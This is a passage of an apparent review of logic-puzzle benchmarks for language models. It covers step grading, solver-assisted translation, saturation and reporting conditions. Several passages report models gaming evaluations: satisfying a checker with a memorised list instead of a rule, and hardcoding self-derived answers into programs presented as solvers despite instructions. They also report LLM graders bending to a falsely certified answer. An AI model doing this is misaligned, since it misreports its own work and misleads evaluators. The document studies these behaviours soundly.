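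### The case for taking right answers seriously

These doubts can be taken too far. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles have about 10¹⁷ possible grids, so a model that repeatedly solves them can't be guessing, and it can't have all the answers stored. Its internal process must depend on the clues in the right way. If reasoning means having a procedure that reliably gets from the clues to the solution, such a model reasons about logic grids. Similarly, a teacher who has seen a student solve many unfamiliar problems doesn't usually ask for further proof that the student can think.

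There is also some evidence that the same puzzles are hard for models and people. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard individual puzzles are for people and for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in five families that include mazes and Minesweeper. The average correlation between people and a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as between two of the models. In Sudoku, the correlation between people and GPT was only 0.17, with a wide margin of error. A model that relied on accidental features of the text would be unlikely to have trouble with the same puzzles as people, although some puzzles may be harder by any method.

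I think the reply succeeds for whole grids, but its success depends on what varies between instances. GPT-5 nano satisfied the ordinary checker on hundreds of different train tasks without finding a rule. Changing the trains and cars between tasks didn't expose this, since a list works for any set of trains, but renaming the objects after the model had answered did. An author who wants to rely on right answers should therefore identify the likely shortcuts and vary what each one depends on.

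### Grading the steps

Another response to the doubts is to mark the working as well as the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) for 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps. For every solution, two AI models debated which step was the first false one, and physicists independently looked for it in 174 of them. The lead author settled the disagreements.

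Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about one in six) contained an error. Exact-match grading gives these the same score as the other 130. A false statement counts as an error even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it, so the share of right answers that depended on an error may be lower than one in six.

Marking steps is also much less reliable than marking answers. The physicists and the AI debate agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both covered, and on whether the working contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. In a trial run with physicists alone, pairs agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time.

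Language models could do this work faster, but they are easily swayed by the answer they are shown. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. Seeing the correct answer helped the models catch many more of the solutions with wrong answers, but it gave no measurable help with solutions that had a right answer and an error in the working, the ones that matter here. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was the certified correct one. The share of flawed solutions the models flagged dropped by 66 percentage points, although the working was unchanged. When the researchers presented a flawless solution and certified a different, wrong answer as correct, the models flagged the solution far more often and usually claimed the error was in an intermediate step. A benchmark that uses a model to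 grade reasoning should therefore keep the reference answer from it.

In a puzzle, a program can check some of the steps. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) split the written reasoning for grid puzzles into single claims, such as "this cell must be empty", and checked each claim against the rules and the solution. They also linked each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. This let them measure how focused the reasoning was:

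η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

Here |V| is the number of claims in the reasoning and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. The entropy H is high if the flow of the argument spreads over many claims and low if it concentrates on a few. Stating the solution of the three-house puzzle takes nine claims, one per cell. If a model makes 36 claims, η is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over all of them, 0.5 when it spreads evenly over 18, and 1 when it spreads evenly over nine.

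One model solved the same puzzle twice, once with focused reasoning and once with many detours. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two solutions. The efficiency measure η had almost no correlation with the length of the reasoning. But an argument with many detours can still be valid, so η doesn't show whether the model reasoned.

Validity is hard to check because it depends on the links between claims. Suppose a model writes "clue 6 says the milk drinker isn't in house 2, so the milk is in house 3". The conclusion is true and passes a check against the solution, but clue 6 alone doesn't rule out house 1. Berdoz and colleagues used a language model to identify the links, then inspected 200 of them by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct. Every new type of puzzle also needs its own list of claims and rules.

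Even a reliable list of errors wouldn't show which ones matter. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the errors in 750 pieces of reasoning about grid puzzles. They then inserted the same kinds of error into otherwise correct partial solutions and let a model continue. Moves that broke a rule appeared in only 2–7% of the reasoning, but inserting one lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles it affected most. Repeating earlier reasoning was very common and did no measurable harm, so a grader that deducted marks for each flaw would mostly penalize repetition.

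The companies behind the strongest models often hide the full reasoning, so outsiders can't grade it. Petty and colleagues studied it indirectly. In their test, a model gets a set of rules for building strings of symbols and has to decide whether the rules can produce a given string. Random guessing would score 50%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%. If o3 guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it solved about 41% of the items.

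Petty and colleagues saw guessing in the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible. On short strings, the models often tried to apply the rules, but as the strings got longer, they turned to hunches about what looked likely. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't part of the language.

The known methods for this task require work roughly proportional to the cube of the string's length. But as strings got longer, the number of tokens the GPT-4.1 models wrote rose and then fell, peaking at about the length where the models began to guess. The token counts of o3 and o4-mini followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also gave up on the rules. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a token count measures only how much a model wrote.

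## What is measured when the model can write its own solver?

Many current models can write a program and run it before they answer. Benchmark authors get their reference answers from a program, so a model with a code tool may be able to get its answers the same way. It still has to describe the problem correctly in code, but it no longer has to make the deductions.

### Translating instead of deducing

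Solving the three-house puzzle by hand takes about seven deductions, and most of them build on earlier ones. Someone who puts the milk in the wrong house will probably get the people and hobbies wrong too. A program needs one line per clue, and no line depends on another. For example, clue 4 becomes "the cook's house number plus one equals the milk drinker's" regardless of the other clues.

The difference between the model's work and the computer's grows with the size of the puzzle. With six houses and six attributes, the model still writes one line per clue, but the computer has about 10¹⁷ possible grids to search. Trying them all would take years, so the model also has to choose a better search method or import a solver.

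The typical mistake also changes. If a model drops the "not" from clue 1, the solver returns a single, complete grid that is wrong, with no indication of an error.

### Logic.py

An early system built on this division of labour came from Meta. Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025), in *Logic.py*, gave a language model a small language based on Python in which it could state a puzzle but didn't have to solve it. The model first defines what a solution looks like, for example three houses that each have a name, a drink and a hobby. It then writes a function that states the clues. Clue 4 would look like this:

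```python
cook = nondet(solution.houses)
assume(cook.hobby == "cooking")
milk = nondet(solution.houses)
assume(milk.drink == "milk")
assert cook.house_number + 1 == milk.house_number
```

Here `nondet` stands for any one of the houses, and the `assume` line narrows it down to the cook's. The last line states the clue. The system converts this to C and passes it to CBMC, a tool for finding bugs in C programs, which searches for houses that meet every condition. If the code has a syntax error or the conditions contradict each other, the model starts again from scratch. The system doesn't check for a second solution.

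With this help, Llama 3.1 70B went from 24.9% to 91.4% on ZebraLogic, and from 6.0% to 88.9% on the puzzles classed as hard. The best unaided model on the leaderboard at the time, o1-preview, scored 71.4%. Kesseli and colleagues say their system won the leaderboard, but the other entries had to find the solutions themselves.

### Zebra puzzles as exact cover

Skaisgiris and colleagues leave even less for the model to write. Their system provides functions for eight types of clue, and the model must only choose the right function for each clue and fill in the names. The functions turn the puzzle into an *exact cover* problem, in which each option covers some of the items on a list and the solver has to pick options that together cover every item exactly once.

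In a zebra puzzle, each clue is an item, and its options are the ways to satisfy it. Clue 4 has two options: cooking in house 1 with milk in house 2, or cooking in house 2 with milk in house 3. Clue 6 also has two: milk in house 1 or milk in house 3. The solver must pick one option per clue, and its picks must agree on where the milk is. House 3 is the only place both clues allow the milk, so the cook is in house 2. Further items ensure that each house gets exactly one name, one drink and one hobby.

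The solver's result goes back to the model, which has to loosen at least one clue if no grid fits, or tighten one if several fit. The table compares this method with direct answers from the same model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The two largest groups come from ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 new puzzles by the same researchers with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes.

| Possible grids | Model solves the puzzle | Model translates for the solver |
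|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 52.1% |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0% | 38.8% |

The solver doesn't help on the smallest puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of direct answers collapses, while the accuracy of translations falls much more slowly. Part of the collapse must come from the 4,096-token limit on direct answers to the ZebraLogic puzzles, which leaves little room for long reasoning. Another model, Devstral Small 2, translated so reliably that puzzle size hardly mattered within ZebraLogic, solving between 96.5% and 99.6% of each size group and 97.9% overall. An average ZebraLogic puzzle has 10.4 clues, so if every failure came from a mistranslated clue, the model translated about 99.8% of the clues correctly.

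### Where code still isn't enough

ZebraLogic's clues come from templates, which makes them unusually easy to translate. HyperLogic-Hard is a better test of encoding because its problems were written in prose first. It has 100 questions, each with a background text of about 8,700 Chinese characters. The backgrounds describe systems of interacting rules, so a model can't split the problem into independent parts. One question requires counting the possible situations, and the answer is 55,002.

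*HyperLogic* compares three conditions. In the first, the model answers directly. In the second, it works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can write and run any code and download solvers. In the third, it also gets the modelling library used to compute the reference answers, and its manual.

| Model | Direct | Sandbox | Sandbox and library | Change from library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% | +1.3 |
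| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% | +5.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% | +7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% | +1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% | +10.6 |

(The direct score for Claude Opus 5 leaves out questions that its service refused to answer.)

No model scores above 16% when it answers directly, and access to the code sandbox adds between 16.7 and 40.1 points. The sandbox also changes the ranking. Kimi K3 is second to last without code and second with it, so the two conditions measure different abilities.

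Five models do better with the library and two do worse, but only the gains for GLM-5.3 and Doubao are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The changes for Claude, Kimi and Grok could easily be due to chance. Doubao used the library in only 8% of its attempts with saved code, but the share in which it imported another solver rose from 18% to 52%. The manual may have led it to use other solvers more often.

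Such a reminder could be useful because most models in the plain sandbox seldom used a solver. Five of the seven wrote ordinary Python in 78–89% of their attempts with saved code, usually a program that listed candidate situations and discarded those that broke a rule.

### What the remaining failures are

The most obvious remaining failure is a misread rule. In one question, a freeze protects part of the money in an account, and an early withdrawal must not take the balance below the protected amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro's sandbox program applied the limit in every case and arrived at the reference answer of 55,002. With the library, it wrote the limit so that it applied only if there had been an early withdrawal. The solver accordingly counted 63,092 situations, a precise answer to a slightly different question. (The sentence that the paper prints could be read either way, so the case may depend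 on the rest of the background.)

Other failures come from asking the solver the wrong question. The lowest score, 15.3% both with and without the library, was on questions about *minimal explanation cores*. These ask for a set of rules that contradict each other, chosen so that dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. Suppose someone adds a seventh clue to the three-house puzzle, "Arnold lives in house 3". One run of a solver shows that the seven clues have no solution, but not why. The model has to run it again with different clues left out. It would find that the new clue already conflicts with clues 2, 4 and 6, because those put Eric in house 3. (Clues 4, 5 and 6 would do as well, so a question about this puzzle would need to accept both answers.)

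*HyperLogic* counts attempts that never produce an answer as wrong, but doesn't report how many there were. One comparison suggests there were many for some models. GLM-5.3 scored 20.7% in the sandbox overall, but 51.6% on a subset of questions that it had answered in both conditions, using the library in one of them. Those questions may also have been easier.

On the easier set, where the models had no tools, 50–64% of each model's errors were missing or surplus cases, and 12–26% were misreadings. A program can loop over every case without dropping or adding any, so misreadings probably make up a larger share of the errors on Hard, but nobody has sorted those errors this way.

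### Does the model solve the puzzle anyway?

A model could also work out the answer in its reasoning and then write a program that just prints it. The output would be correct, and a scorer would count it as a solver's work. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 attempts for this behavior, by three models on logic grids, block stacking, and two kinds of scheduling. The researchers instructed the models to leave the solving to the program. They chose models whose full reasoning is visible, which excludes those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services.

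The models did at least some of the solving themselves in 85% of the attempts, and spent 24% of their reasoning tokens on it. On ZebraLogic, the average rose from 532 tokens on the smallest third of the puzzles to 4,148 on the largest. But the programs seldom used the result. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took over something the model had worked out:

- 47 programs simply printed the answer. For the three houses, this would be a single line that prints the finished grid.
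- 88 programs had part of the answer built in. A model might deduce that the milk is in house 3, write that into the program, and let it search the remaining 72 grids.
- 28 programs did a full search, but in an order that led to the answer the model already had.

Fewer than 3% of the programs, 47 in all, only printed an answer, and 40 of those came from one model on one scheduling task. Most programs instead wasted effort by recomputing what the model had just worked out.

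A program that just prints the answer from the model's reasoning doesn't give the protection against mistakes in that reasoning that a solver is supposed to give. When the reasoning reached a wrong answer, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently still found a correct answer. When the reasoning was right, all the types of program did well, so you can't tell from their output which type a model wrote.

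Warning the models not to solve the problem in their reasoning reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. In the scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues instead hid every name, time and place behind a placeholder such as T1, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This reduced solving in the reasoning by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

A benchmark author could adapt this for logic grids by hiding the house numbers in clues 1, 3 and 6, which would become "Arnold does not live in house A", "the photographer does not live in house B" and "the milk drinker does not live in house C". The model would then have to write a program that takes A, B and C as input. Of the 27 ways to fill in the three numbers, eight give a puzzle with a single solution, and all eight solutions are different, so a program that prints a fixed grid would pass only one of the eight tests. Replacing "Eric"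 with "Person 1" wouldn't help, because the puzzle is just as solvable with other names.

### How quickly the benchmarks fill up

Two years took ZebraLogic from a hard test to one that strong models pass without tools.

| Date | Model | Help | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 33.4% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | none | 81.0% |
| February 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | Logic.py and a solver | 91.4% |
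| 2026 | Devstral Small 2 | exact-cover solver | 97.9% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none | 98.5% |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | none | 99.5% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 100% |

The last three scores, from *HyperLogic*, are for a sample of 200 puzzles, so the best and worst differ by three puzzles. Two other logic benchmarks in the same comparison, TruthQuest and SATBench, are just as saturated, with every score at 97% or higher. The three models can no longer be distinguished on any of these benchmarks, and a code tool could add almost nothing to their scores.

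Pencil Puzzle Bench, which uses visual logic puzzles such as Nurikabe, was much harder in early 2026. Waugh found that models released before late 2024 solved almost none of it. Answering in a single reply, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% without reasoning and 27.0% with the most reasoning. The best result in the makers' March announcement, Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), is 56.0%, also from GPT-5.2, which was tested on 84 of the 300 puzzles. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so this figure is probably well out of date.

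The model that scored 56.0% could have its moves checked but couldn't run its own programs, so the score also doesn't measure what a model with a code tool could do. The solver that verified the puzzles is publicly available, and a model that could install it might only need to copy the board into the right format.

### Do larger puzzles help?

When models saturate a benchmark, the easiest fix is to raise the size setting in the generator. ZebraExtreme does this, with up to 10⁴⁶ possible grids. Without a solver, the models that Skaisgiris and colleagues tested solved between 0% and 1.25% of it. One of the models that scored 0%, gpt-oss-20b, reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens before answering in every attempt, so its score has little to do with logic. With the exact-cover solver, it solved 84.75%. None of the models tested had more than 30 billion parameters, and the strongest current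 models might do far better without a solver, since they have already saturated ZebraLogic.

Larger puzzles test whether a model can stay accurate over a longer text, even if it only translates the clues. If Devstral Small 2 had kept its 99.8% accuracy per clue, its success rate would have dropped to 50% only on puzzles with more than 300 clues. It was already at 50% in the largest ZebraExtreme group, whose puzzles have at most 80 cells to fill in and surely far fewer than 300 clues. Its translation of each clue must therefore have become less reliable as the text got longer. This is a weakness in translation rather than deduction, and it matters to anyone who wants a model to encode a long contract or timetable.

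Solution length is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the pencil puzzles, the number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The repetitiveness of the moves, measured by how well a compression program could shrink the move list, explained about 39%. A long solution that repeats a pattern may be easier than a short one that needs a new idea at each step.

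In the TopoBench experiments, a model continued from partial solutions with planted errors. A similar test could separate failures caused by length from failures of reasoning. A benchmark author could give the model a large puzzle that is already mostly filled in, without errors. If the model finishes it as reliably as a small puzzle, its failures on the full version probably come from the length. If it still fails, the large puzzle contains some harder step.

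Changing the question seems more promising than enlarging the puzzle. On HyperLogic-Hard, models in the sandbox correctly answered 57.1% of the questions about speakers who may be lying about each other, but only 15.3% of those about minimal explanation cores. The backgrounds were similar and the models had the same tools for both, so the difference shows that they can't yet find minimal explanation cores well.

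### What to state about tools, time and tokens

A score from a model with tools is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. "With code" could mean a Python interpreter with only the standard library, or a computer with internet access and any solver the model can download. Internet access may also let the model look up the answer to a published puzzle. The software around the model also affects its score. HyperLogic ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and the other models in Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the difference between the models' scores may come from the software.

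Whether a crude program is good enough depends on time and hardware. HyperLogic allowed three hours per attempt, two processor cores and 10 GB of memory. Some of the programs that tried every case might have finished on a faster machine. Hidden limits also matter. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, what appeared to be a provider's time limit cut off many of GPT-5.2's single replies.

Token limits can make harder puzzles look easier than simpler ones. With the exact-cover solver and feedback, gpt-oss-20b solved 33.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic's largest size group, but 94.2% in the next larger size group, which is in ZebraExtreme. The likely reason is that the limit was 4,096 tokens for the ZebraLogic group and 30,720 for the ZebraExtreme group. However, according to the paper's appendix, the lower limit applied only to direct answers. If so, the result is hard to explain.

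A benchmark should also state what feedback the tools give the model. Skaisgiris and colleagues tell the model when its encoding allows several grids, which works only because every zebra puzzle has exactly one solution. Kesseli and colleagues did not tell their model that the solution is unique. On ZebraLogic, the feedback about multiple grids raised gpt-oss-20b from 69.4% to 84.7% but did not help Devstral Small 2, so such feedback can change how models rank.

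A report is most informative when it gives each model's score with and without tools on the same instances and publishes the programs the models wrote. HyperLogic requires each model to save its final script, although it scores only the answer. The wrong condition in DeepSeek's script for the account question was visible only because the script had been saved.
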